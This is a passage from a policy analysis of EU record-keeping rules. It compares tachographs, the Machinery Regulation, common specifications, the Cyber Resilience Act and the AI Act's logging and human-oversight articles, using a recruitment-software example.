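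A police officer at the roadside checks the driver's card against the rules. EU law requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, for example, so a record of five hours' driving without a break shows a breach. The log is easy to use because the rule sets a numerical limit. No such number defines a fair ranking of job applicants, so even with a complete log, an inspector would have to judge whether the ranking was fair.

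Officers can also read some data by short-range radio as a lorry passes. The data include sensor faults, power interruptions and attempted security breaches, and help officers decide which lorries to stop. The law does not allow automatic fines based on these data.

Drivers and hauliers have a motive to tamper with the tachograph. A magnet on the motion sensor can make a moving lorry appear to be parked. Newer tachographs detect this by comparing the sensor's readings with satellite positions. Roadside checks are a poor guide to the share of all lorries with manipulated devices, because officers tend to stop suspicious vehicles and miss well-hidden manipulation.

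Satellite signals can be faked too, so the tachograph version required in newly registered vehicles from 21 August 2023 was meant to authenticate them, but the authentication service of Galileo, the EU's satellite system, was not ready. The Commission kept the date and allowed "transitional" tachographs in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980. Hauliers got a usable device on time, but officers had to work without the full protection against faked positions.

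This response differed from the postponement for radio equipment. It worked because the missing feature was a small part of a device that already recorded driving time. An AI provider could similarly start by logging timestamps and software versions while experts argue about the remaining events, but only if someone with authority says this is enough for now.

### Machinery: three duties to keep records

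The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It contains three recording duties that depend on general wording:

1. A machine must "collect evidence of a legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software", and of changes to the software or its configuration. The same applies to interventions in certain hardware that gives access to critical software.
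2. Its control system must keep a "tracing log" of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into use. The log must be available for five years after the upload.
3. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, must also record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and retain them for one year.

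Suppose a warehouse robot uses a camera and a learning system to detect people and stop before it hits them. A technician installs version 4 of the detection software in March 2027, and the robot injures a worker in May. The tracing log should show that version 4 was running. An inspector can test the log fairly easily by installing a new version and looking for the entry.

It is much less clear what the robot has to record about its decision not to stop. The manufacturer could save only the command to the wheels, or also the objects the software detected and the confidence score for each, or the camera image itself.

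The cost depends heavily on which data the robot must keep for each decision. If it makes ten decisions a second for 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, it makes 144 million decisions a year. At 100 bytes per decision, the data comes to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. With a 100-kilobyte image for each decision, it comes to about 14 terabytes.

The manufacturer might also dispute that the duty applies. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a system that learned from examples in the factory and no longer changes could arguably fall outside the term, although an injured worker would need a record just as much.

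The retention periods can also hinder an investigation. If an authority opens one 14 months after the accident, it can still find out which software version was running, but the manufacturer may lawfully have deleted the record of the decision. Both kinds of data serve only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, and the Regulation gives the worker no right to use them in a claim for damages.

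### No cited standard yet

The European Commission requested standards for the new Machinery Regulation on 20 January 2025, exactly two years before it applies. *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists revisions of existing standards separately from new ones, which were to cover self-evolving machinery and protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to software and data. According to *New Machinery Regulation*, an article by IBF Solutions, a firm that sells software for CE marking, the standards bodies missed the January 2026 deadline for adopting some of the priority standards.

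By 21 October 2026, three months before the duties apply, the Commission had not cited any standard under the Regulation. IBF Solutions expected a first list by the end of the year, containing most of the more than 800 standards cited under the old directive. The standards bodies have been comparing these standards with the new requirements, and the Commission plans to add restrictions where a standard does not cover a requirement. In October it showed the machinery expert group an example for two-roll mills, which process rubber and plastics. The example included possible restrictions for the requirements on protection against corruption and on control systems, which contain all three recording duties.

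A mill maker could follow a cited standard for the rollers and the emergency stop and still have no presumption of conformity for the log. The Commission used the same method for radio equipment in 2025, but here it applies to hundreds of standards at once.

A new standard, EN 50742, is meant to fill part of the gap. IBF Solutions reports that CENELEC began work on it in summer 2024, before the formal order, and that it has reached the final draft. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, records a publication target of October 2026 and efforts to get the standard cited before January 2027.

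Even if EN 50742 were cited promptly, it would not cover the hardest duty, which is to keep records of safety decisions for one year. According to the draft's catalogue entry, the standard covers protection against corruption and the related points on control systems, including the five-year software tracing log. The entry does not mention the one-year records, and it excludes the safety of control systems. The standards bodies have thus made the most progress on the tracing log, whose contents an engineer can specify fairly precisely.

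Industry groups asked for a delay to the requirements on corruption and control systems, to line them up with the Cyber Resilience Act. In April the European Commission replied that it did not foresee a delay and was giving priority to the standards. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B", and the Commission took note of the suggestion.

The consequences of not having a cited standard depend on the machine. Machines in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I always need a notified body. Makers of machines in Part B can assess their own products only if they fully apply standards that cover all the relevant requirements, so a missing logging standard could prevent them from doing so. Makers of machines outside Annex I can use internal control regardless.

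Under the Regulation, a lack of standards can also be a reason for outside review. A category of machinery belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and has no harmonised standards or common specifications. This partly returns to the cautious approach ministers took in 1985.

### A separate track for AI in machines

Under the original AI Act, the maker of the warehouse robot would have had to meet two sets of requirements for the same safety system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also set the new dates for high-risk systems, changed this in July 2026 by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the requirements come through the law for each product instead.

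The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for other Annex I products.

Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by two more, so the Commission should adopt the text by about the end of March 2028. Manufacturers would then have four months with the final wording, unless the Commission adopts it earlier. By then, the Regulation's own recording duties will have applied for more than a year. The Commission will need to explain how the existing one-year record of safety decisions relates to the new AI log, or the robot maker may end up keeping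 both.

Until the Commission cites AI standards or adopts common specifications under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk AI system that follows the corresponding standards or specifications under the AI Act is presumed to meet the machinery requirements on AI. This means machine makers do not have to wait for a second set of standards. But if the AI Act standards are late, manufacturers will have no standards to rely on.

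The amendment also narrows which systems are covered. An AI system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The robot's detection of people qualifies, but software that only plans an efficient route through the warehouse does not. If a badly planned route contributes to an accident, the AI log may therefore not cover the route-planning software.

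### Fixed lists and general purposes

The recording duties differ mainly in how much an inspector can check without first settling what the law means.

| Duty | What to record | How long to keep it | What an inspector can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Listed data with set formats | Locked after an airbag fires, otherwise until newer events overwrite it | The UN list and a crash test |
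| Tachograph | Listed data on driving and the device | At the roadside, drivers must account for the current day and the previous 56 days | Legal limits on driving time |
| Machinery, software changes | Interventions and versions of safety software | Five years after an upload | A trial update; the standard is still a draft |
| Machinery, safety decisions | Data on the decision-making process | One year | The manufacturer's own reasoning |

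The weakness of a list is that its authors must foresee what investigators will need. Car recorders, for example, have a trigger threshold of an 8 km/h change in speed within 150 milliseconds. If a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a pedestrian weighing 75 kilograms at 50 km/h, the collision slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h. Hard braking would take off roughly another 5 km/h in that time, which still leaves the total below the threshold. Unless the car has a pop-up bonnet or a similar system, a fatal collision with a pedestrian may leave no record.

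To remedy this, the Commission and Germany proposed in November 2024 making automatic emergency braking a further trigger for recording, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 160*. A draft from August 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), includes this trigger and adds data on blind-spot monitoring, warnings to drowsy or distracted drivers, and newer assistance systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that another draft would raise sampling rates to ten readings a second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 1.4 metres between readings instead of seven.

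Under the August draft, countries would have to accept new approvals under the older rules until September 2031, almost seven years after the proposal, and some existing approvals until September 2033. Carmakers need time to redesign hardware, whereas an AI provider could change its log with a software update. But the negotiations alone have already taken two years.

General wording adapts faster than a fixed list. If the provider of the ranking software added an AI interviewer next year, a duty to record relevant events could cover the interviews at once, whereas a list written for rankings would miss them. The objection to lists is stronger for AI than for cars, because all cars have brakes and a steering wheel. A single list for job applications, border control and exam marking would either be very short or contain many fields that make no sense for most systems.

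That flexibility is useful only if someone checks how firms use it. Under internal control, a provider can overlook the interviews as easily as a list's drafters can, and no authority may notice until an applicant complains. With a list, an inspector can at least find which of the listed fields are missing.

The two approaches can be combined. UNECE's data formats are minimum requirements that carmakers may exceed, and adding triggers or data need not make a car a new type for approval. A standard for recruitment software could likewise require the software to record every ranking, the software version and each time a recruiter overruled the result, and include a test for each requirement. The provider would then have to use its own risk analysis to identify any further events to record. An inspector could check the required records in an afternoon and spend the remaining time assessing whether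 the provider's additions were sufficient.

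## Common specifications as the legal fallback, 2019 to 2026

If the standards for machine records are late, the Machinery Regulation lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act give it the same power. But under all three laws, the Commission has to wait until the standards bodies have failed, which may be too late to have a specification ready when the duty applies.

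### From blood tests to a general tool

The blood-test specifications of 2002 did not depend on a failure by the standards bodies. The medical device regulations of 2017 were almost as permissive, letting the Commission adopt common specifications if no harmonised standard existed, if existing standards were insufficient, or if it needed to address a public health concern.

Outside medicine, legislators put versions of this fallback into laws on public websites and inland waterway vessels in 2016, and into laws on fertilisers and accessible products in 2019. The fertiliser law allows the Commission to adopt common specifications when it observes undue delays in the standards it has requested. The laws of 2023 and 2024 on machinery, AI and cybersecurity set a stricter test for doing so.

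In a staff paper of May 2025, the European Commission (2025) listed ten laws that allowed common specifications. The list omits the Cyber Resilience Act, which also allows them, so there were at least eleven. The Commission concedes that the conditions vary from law to law, which makes the system harder to predict.

### What has to go wrong first

Article 41 of the AI Act, Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation and Article 27 of the Cyber Resilience Act have most of their conditions in common. The Commission must first have requested a standard. Then one of these things must have happened:

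- The standards bodies refused the request.
- They missed its deadline.
- They delivered a standard that does not comply with it.

Another condition is that no standard has been cited for the requirement and the Commission does not expect to cite one within a "reasonable period". None of the three laws defines that period.

The Commission then informs the member states' committee on standardisation that it considers the conditions met, and consults on a draft specification. National representatives vote on it by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of the countries with 65% of the EU's population. Parliament has no vote. Following the specification gives a firm the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. If the Commission later cites a standard for the same requirement, it must repeal the overlapping part of the specification.

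The main differences between the three laws are as follows.

| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional ground for acting | The standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights | None | None |
| Who is consulted | An advisory forum that includes industry, civil society and academics | Expert bodies and stakeholders | Expert bodies and stakeholders |
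| What a firm using its own solution must show | That it meets the law's requirements at a level at least equivalent to the specification | That it meets the law's requirements | That it meets the law's requirements |

The AI Act thus makes a common specification the minimum. Suppose a specification required providers of recruitment software to log each time a recruiter overruled a ranking. A provider that recorded only a weekly total would have to show that its log was just as good, which would be difficult because an investigator could not find an individual applicant in it. Under the wording of the other two laws, a firm could still argue that a less detailed record met the general requirement.

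The additional ground for fundamental rights is narrower than it looks, because the Commission cannot write a specification for a requirement that a cited standard already covers. If the Commission found after citing an AI logging standard that it did not adequately protect applicants' rights, it would first have to withdraw or restrict the citation. The ground is therefore most useful if the Commission notices the problem while assessing the standard.

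The "reasonable period" condition may be the biggest obstacle to a common specification for AI logging. The European draft has entered public enquiry, so the Commission can plausibly expect to cite a standard eventually. As the draft advances, a common specification becomes harder to justify, even if the expected date keeps slipping. Repeated short delays could therefore block the fallback for years.

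### How long adoption takes

Medical devices provide the best record of common specifications in use. The specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses took 15 months to go from an agreed draft to adoption.

At that pace, the Commission would have needed an agreed draft on AI logging by early September 2026 to adopt a specification by 2 December 2027. It would need one by early May 2027 to meet the later date of 2 August 2028. A specification for logging alone could take less time, since the medical specifications covered several very different products. But the Commission would still have to consult the advisory forum, obtain EU countries' votes and leave providers time to change their software.

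Some priority standards for machinery are already late, so the first condition may be met for those. The case for a common specification is strongest for the one-year record of safety decisions, which the nearly finished standard on software changes does not appear to cover.

Legislators chose to postpone obligations under the AI Act. In the recitals to the European Union's July 2026 amendments, they attributed this to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. A common specification could have supplied the missing technical rules, but it would not have sped up the creation of national authorities.

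### The plan to extend the tool

In May 2025 the Commission proposed adding common specifications to 16 older product laws, including those on radio equipment, lifts and protective equipment. It wanted firms to have a reliable way to show compliance by the time legal duties took effect.

Part of the urgency came from the dispute with ISO and IEC over free access to standards. The European Commission reported that it had received no standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024, and that 117 were missing. 28% of CEN's harmonised standards are based on ISO standards, and 67% of CENELEC's are based on IEC standards. According to the staff paper, the shortage was already disrupting the opening of biobanks and the sale of certain medical devices, and would soon affect heat pumps.

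The paper also cites a survey of 50 industry respondents, of whom only 20% were satisfied with how long harmonised standards take to develop. The survey is good evidence of frustration, but it does not show that officials would be faster. The Commission described the process for common specifications as less cumbersome, although its experience with medical devices gives little support for this.

The paper also overstates the cost of lacking a cited standard. It suggests that firms without one have to pay for an outside assessment, which is true for some products but not for the ranking software.

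*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), criticised the proposed conditions as vague. The proposal would have let the Commission adopt common specifications where standards did not exist or were unavailable, or where the matter was urgent, and did not explicitly require it to consider harmonised standards first. The Commission would therefore have had more freedom under these older laws than under the AI Act.

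In its negotiating position of September 2025, the Council insisted that common specifications were only a last resort, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of small mid-caps*. Parliament's internal market committee adopted its own amendments in February 2026 (European Parliament, *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications*, 2026).

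Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Council presidency and European Parliament reached provisional agreement on digital-by-default regulation* reports that the deal amends 20 product laws, four more than the 16 because some changes concern only digital paperwork. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* describes common specifications under the deal as a route for "limited cases", which is closer to the Council's position than to the Commission's original text. A provisional agreement becomes law only once Parliament and the Council formally adopt it.

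The Commission also planned to revise the rules on standardisation, the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance together, as a "European Product Act". KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* gave the end of September 2026 as the target for the standardisation proposal, which the Commission published in early October. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would clarify the use of common specifications as a "targeted fallback" and let the Commission use technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies more often. For AI logging, these outside specifications could eventually provide an alternative to both a late European standard and a text written by officials.

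Parliament and the Council are still examining the October proposal, so it is unlikely to help providers much before December 2027. In early December, three associations of small firms welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small businesses, according to SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

### Who should write the rules?

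BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, fears "a parallel system" in which the Commission relies on its own specifications instead of standards. Its paper *Common specifications* accepts these specifications as a temporary fallback, provided the criteria are strict and the texts receive the same scrutiny as standards. KAN published a critical assessment of common specifications in October 2024.

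Kommerskollegium raises two concerns about common specifications. National delegations and representatives of small firms, consumers and social interests can take part when the standards bodies draft a text, but it is unclear who would draft a common specification or whether these groups would have the same access. World Trade Organization rules also call for technical regulations to build on international standards, so a specification that departed from those standards could make trade harder.

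Copyright makes it harder for the Commission to use common specifications to replace the standards that ISO and IEC are withholding. If a specification reused an ISO or IEC text, everyone would expect to read it for free, and the copyright owners might sue. Avoiding those texts could make European requirements diverge from those in other markets.

The case for a public fallback is strongest where a standard affects people's rights. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would take place in standardisation, where civil society has little influence. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted standards to cover technical matters, not define fundamental rights. Neither argument shows that Commission officials would write better rules, but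 governments vote on a common specification, and citizens can hold governments to account.

Industry can reply that the Commission has few engineers and would have to consult many of the same experts. The Commission answers that a specification is temporary and that firms need some legal certainty while they wait for standards. It also says that even national standards bodies recognised the acute problems caused by missing standards and saw value in uniform conditions for common specifications.

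But a provider might redesign its log to follow a temporary specification, only for the Commission to cite a standard with different requirements a year later. The provider would lose the presumption of conformity once the Commission repealed the specification, unless the Commission allowed a transition period. The Commission generally allowed 18 months for updated medical standards.

Both sides have a point about AI logging, because specifying it involves both technical decisions and decisions about rights. Engineers are better placed to decide how to format a timestamp or protect a log against tampering. But there is a good argument for letting a public authority decide whether a rejected applicant should be able to find out that a recruiter overruled the software. A short common specification could list a few events that must be logged and leave the format to the standard. It would also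 be easier to write than a complete set of logging rules, though the Commission would still have to show that the legal conditions were met.

### The Cyber Resilience Act as a test

The Cyber Resilience Act will show how these conditions work under a tight deadline. Its first major duties began on 11 September 2026, when manufacturers had to start reporting severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties could start without harmonised standards because the law sets the deadlines and specifies what to report.

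The security requirements for products apply from 11 December 2027 and are much more general. The Commission requested 41 standards, or groups of standards, in February 2025. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) divides them into general standards for all products and specific ones for particular types.

The standards bodies published the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act on 18 November 2026, about 21 months after the request. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the standard sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity throughout a product's life, and that more than 30 others are in preparation. The standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

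In December 2025 the standards bodies reported developments that affected their timetable. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618*, dated July 2026, would adjust some deadlines.

| Standards | Number of entries | Deadline in the draft | Time left before 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design based on risk, and handling of vulnerabilities | 2 | 30 October 2026 | Over 13 months |
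| Particular products, such as browsers, routers and baby monitors | 26 | 31 December 2026 | Over 11 months |
| Other general requirements, including logging | 13 | 30 October 2027 | 6 weeks |

The logging entry covers recording or monitoring "relevant internal activity", with an opt-out for the user. Its wording is close to the AI Act's duty to log relevant events, and its standard is among the last to arrive.

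Six weeks is very little time for the Commission to assess and cite a standard and for manufacturers to apply it. The Commission took almost six months to cite the radio equipment standards after CEN approved them. At the same pace, it would cite the general logging standard in late April 2028, more than four months after the requirement takes effect.

Common specifications are unlikely to fill this gap. Because the standards bodies accepted the request, the Commission can normally adopt a specification only if they miss the deadline of 30 October 2027 or deliver an unsuitable standard. If they miss the deadline, the Commission will have six weeks to draft a specification, consult on it and obtain a vote, far less than the 15 months needed for contact lenses. To make the fallback useful, the Commission would have to set earlier deadlines for the standards or prepare a draft before it knows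 whether it may adopt one.

The gap would affect manufacturers differently. Baby monitors, for example, are on the Act's list of important products, in the class whose manufacturers can use internal control only if they fully apply a cited standard, a common specification or a suitable certification scheme. Otherwise they need a notified body. But a product standard for baby monitors is due at the end of 2026. If it covers the logging requirement and the Commission cites it within six months, manufacturers will have more than five months to apply it.

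An ordinary smart lamp has no product standard on the list. Its maker can still use internal control, so it does not risk waiting for a notified body, but it may have to decide alone which activity is relevant. The draft timetable gives priority to products whose makers could otherwise need an outside assessment. This is a sensible way to avoid queues, but it leaves the longest gap without a standard for products whose logs no one outside the firm checks before sale. The provider of the ranking software is in much the same position as the lamp maker.

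The February 2025 request also expires on 30 November 2027, and the July draft would change only the list of standards and their deadlines. If the logging standard is more than a month late, the Commission will have to extend the request or issue a new one.

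## What the AI Act requires on logging and human oversight

Without a cited standard or a common specification, the provider of the ranking software has to work from the AI Act itself, where four short articles contain most of what it needs. Article 12 covers what a high-risk system must be able to record, and Article 14 covers how people must be able to oversee it. Articles 19 and 26 set out who keeps the logs and who supervises the system in use. Parliament and the Council changed much of the Act in July 2026, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex did not change these four articles. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes them in full.

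### Three purposes for a log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The log has to make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, so the system must be able to record events relevant for:

1. identifying situations in which it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
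2. helping the provider monitor it after sale;
3. helping the deployer monitor it in operation.

A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For example, an employer might start using the ranking software to choose staff for promotion. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. A log that records what kind of list the software ranked would help reveal the change.

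According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical file. The provider therefore has some influence over how much traceability the law requires of its product.

Human oversight is not one of the three purposes, so it is debatable whether the ranking software has to log each time a recruiter overrules it. The best argument that it does is that the rules on monitoring after sale require the provider to collect data for evaluating whether the system still meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A log of overruled rankings would help with this, because recruiters who never overrule the software may be trusting it too much. The provider could reply that a log only has to "facilitate" this monitoring and that it can survey employers about overruled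 rankings, but that reply is fairly weak because recruiters who accept every ranking out of habit are unlikely to report it.

Article 12 also regulates only what the system can record, and does not require anyone to keep logging switched on. The provider can largely solve this problem by telling employers to keep it on in the instructions for use, which employers must follow. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

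### A fixed list for remote biometric identification

Legislators were more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras in a station. The European Commission's *Article 12*, its online edition of the provision, gives the minimum that these systems must record:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database that the system searched;
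- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

An inspector can check these items one by one, but the list has gaps. If a camera compares 50,000 faces with a watch list and reports three matches, the list of logging items requires the input data for only those three. This protects the other 49,997 people's privacy, but it leaves no image to examine if the system missed a suspect. The logging list also omits the similarity score and the threshold for reporting a match, which an investigator would want after a wrongful arrest.

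The people named in the log carry out a check that Article 14 requires. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. The exception may therefore remove the safeguard in fields where a false match can do particular harm.

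The Act does not require a second reviewer for the ranking software, nor does it expressly require the log to identify the recruiter. The software's provider can even use the biometric list to argue for recording less, since legislators would not have needed to include human reviewers in that list if Article 12 already required every high-risk system to log them.

### What overseers must be able to do

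Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
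- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

A recruiter using the ranking software should know, for instance, that a score of 82 does not mean an 82% chance of success in the job. The recruiter should also be able to invite an applicant whom the software ranked near the bottom.

Under Article 26, the employer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A trainee who needs a manager's permission to overrule a ranking probably lacks the authority. The employer must also monitor the software according to the instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the software as instructed may endanger applicants' rights, it must stop and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

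The Act does not define how to measure whether oversight is effective. The JRC wanted standards to set criteria for testing this, with real people taking part where necessary. A provider could put 50 deliberately misplaced applications into a trial and count how many the recruiters correct, but the Act sets no pass mark.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs that are under their control. The provider will probably hold most of them if the ranking software runs as a web service, and the employer will if it runs on the employer's servers. Sometimes the provider's log contains the ranking while the employer's personnel system contains the rejection. Neither Article 19 nor Article 26 requires them to use matching reference numbers, so an investigator may struggle to match the two records.

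The provider and the deployer must both keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years. Several years after a disputed ranking, an authority may therefore be able to read what the software was designed to log, but not the log itself.

Other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum, and both articles refer in particular to data protection law. The AI Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which generally allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it.

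Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 1 March 2028, and in May she asks it to delete her data. The employer can probably refuse to delete the log entry before 1 September because the AI Act requires it to keep the entry until then. After that date, it needs another reason to keep the entry, such as a possible discrimination claim. If she complains to an authority in October, the employer may already have deleted the entry, and may have done nothing wrong. But she could argue that six months was too short for recruitment software, since the law requires an "appropriate" period and six months is only the minimum.

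### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. The table compares the main provisions on logs and oversight.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Logging had to conform to recognised standards or common specifications | No such requirement |
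| Period covered | While the system operates | Over the system's lifetime |
| Purposes | Detecting risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring after sale | Also monitoring by the deployer |
| Retention | An appropriate period | An appropriate period of at least six months |
| People in charge of oversight | The deployer organises its own resources | They need competence, training, authority and support |
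| Identification by remote biometrics | Two people verify it | Two competent people verify it separately, with exceptions for police, border and asylum work |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

A compromise text from the negotiations, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 12*, already contains the three purposes in almost their final wording.

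The most important change for the period before standards exist is that legislators dropped the requirement to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. If they had kept it, a provider could hardly have complied before such documents existed. Under the final wording, the duty can apply without them, as the ministers of 1985 intended. But legislators did not add detail of their own to replace the reference to standards. The only detailed list covers remote biometric identification, and it was already in the proposal.

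### Two logs for the same vacancy

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. The software ranks them, and a recruiter invites 20 and rejects the rest. One rejected applicant, ranked 214th, suspects age discrimination. The Act leaves the provider to make choices that determine what an investigator can find out. The table shows two possible designs.

| Choice left open | Sparse log | Rich log |
|---|---|---|
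| Which events? | Start and end of each ranking run, errors and software updates | Also each applicant's ranking, each opened application, each overruled ranking and each rejection |
| How much detail? | Totals for each vacancy | One entry per applicant and event, with the time and the recruiter's staff number |
| Are inputs and outputs stored? | No | Yes: the application data that the software used, the score and the rank |
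| Protection against alteration? | A password | Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so a later change is detectable |
| Evidence of human oversight? | The number of overruled rankings | Who opened each application, for how long, and what they decided |
| Retention and privacy? | Six months, with almost no personal data | One year, with applicants' names replaced by numbers |

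The provider of the sparse log can argue that logged errors reveal risks, that logged updates reveal modifications, and that totals are enough for monitoring. It can add that legislators required individual records only for remote biometric identification, and that data protection law discourages it from collecting more data.

The argument for the rich log is that the software's purpose is to rank individuals, so a log that cannot trace an individual ranking hardly seems appropriate to that purpose. Discrimination is also a risk to fundamental rights, and a log that records only totals may hide it.

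The case for individual records is more persuasive, but Article 12 does not clearly rule out the sparse design, and it does not require every feature of the rich one. A provider could reasonably record each ranking and decision without timing how long recruiters read. Timing also means monitoring the recruiters, who have their own privacy rights.

The Act contains especially little on tampering with logs. Article 12 does not mention it, and the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 concerns attacks by unauthorised outsiders on the system's use, outputs or performance. The provider and the employer, who may have the strongest motive to edit an embarrassing entry, are authorised users. Even the chained codes in the rich log help only if someone else regularly receives a copy of the latest code. Otherwise, whoever controls the log can change an entry and recalculate the codes after it.

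The difference between the designs becomes clear once the applicant complains.

| Investigator's question | Sparse log | Rich log |
|---|---|---|
| Which software version ranked her? | Yes, from the time of the run | Yes |
| Why did she come 214th? | No | Partly, if the provider kept the old version and can run it again on the same data |
| Did a recruiter open her application? | No | Yes |
| Did the recruiter really review it? | No | It may show that the recruiter did not, but cannot prove that they did |
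| Does the software rank older applicants lower? | No | Only if the investigator can establish the applicants' ages |
| Has anyone altered the log? | No | Usually, if someone else holds a copy of the codes |

The hardest question is whether the recruiter really reviewed the applications. If the rich log shows that the recruiter opened and rejected 380 applications in 19 minutes, or three seconds each, it would be difficult to call that a review. If it shows 90 seconds each, or nine and a half hours in total, the recruiter might have read carefully or might have left each application open while doing something else. Asking for a written reason would help a little, although a recruiter can paste the same reason into every rejection.

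The Act requires the employer to tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to help decide on her application. If she believes the decision harmed her fundamental rights, she can generally ask for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer with the sparse log would have to rely on the recruiter's memory to answer. The Act does not give her a right to see the log, but data protection law generally lets her request the personal data it contains about her.

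### Who checks the design before sale

Annex III groups high-risk uses into eight areas. For seven of them, including employment, education and law enforcement, internal control is the only conformity assessment procedure, whether or not harmonised standards exist.

Under this procedure, the provider first confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the technical file against the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the file. The file must describe any trade-offs in the technical solutions, so the provider of the sparse log has to explain there why it records only totals.

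The eighth area, biometrics, covers remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics. A provider in this area may use internal control only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system, or the market surveillance authority must do so if police, immigration or asylum services will use it. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the outside assessment covers only the restricted part. A provider that follows cited standards for everything except logging would probably need a notified body too, since it could not show full compliance through standards.

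For products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, providers follow the assessment procedure in the product law. Some of those laws allow internal control if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments contain two statements about this option that are hard to reconcile:

- The manufacturer may use it only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements and it has applied them.
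- The manufacturer does not have to involve a notified body only because the product contains a high-risk AI system.

If the AI standards are late, a manufacturer could need a notified body under the first statement, while the second suggests that it can still assess its own product. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's duties there, including logging duties.

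The way the ranking software is assessed could also change. The Commission may extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Does the presumption of conformity cover log-keeping?

Even a finished logging standard would probably leave some of these duties without a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40(1), a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements for the system itself, which are in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The obligations of providers and deployers are in Section 3.

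| Duty | Article | Section | Covered by the presumption in Article 40(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a system that can log relevant events | 12 | 2 | Yes, as far as the standard covers it |
| Design the system for human oversight | 14 | 2 | Yes, as far as the standard covers it |
| Provider keeps the logs | 19 | 3 | No |
| Deployer assigns competent people, monitors and keeps the logs | 26 | 3 | No |

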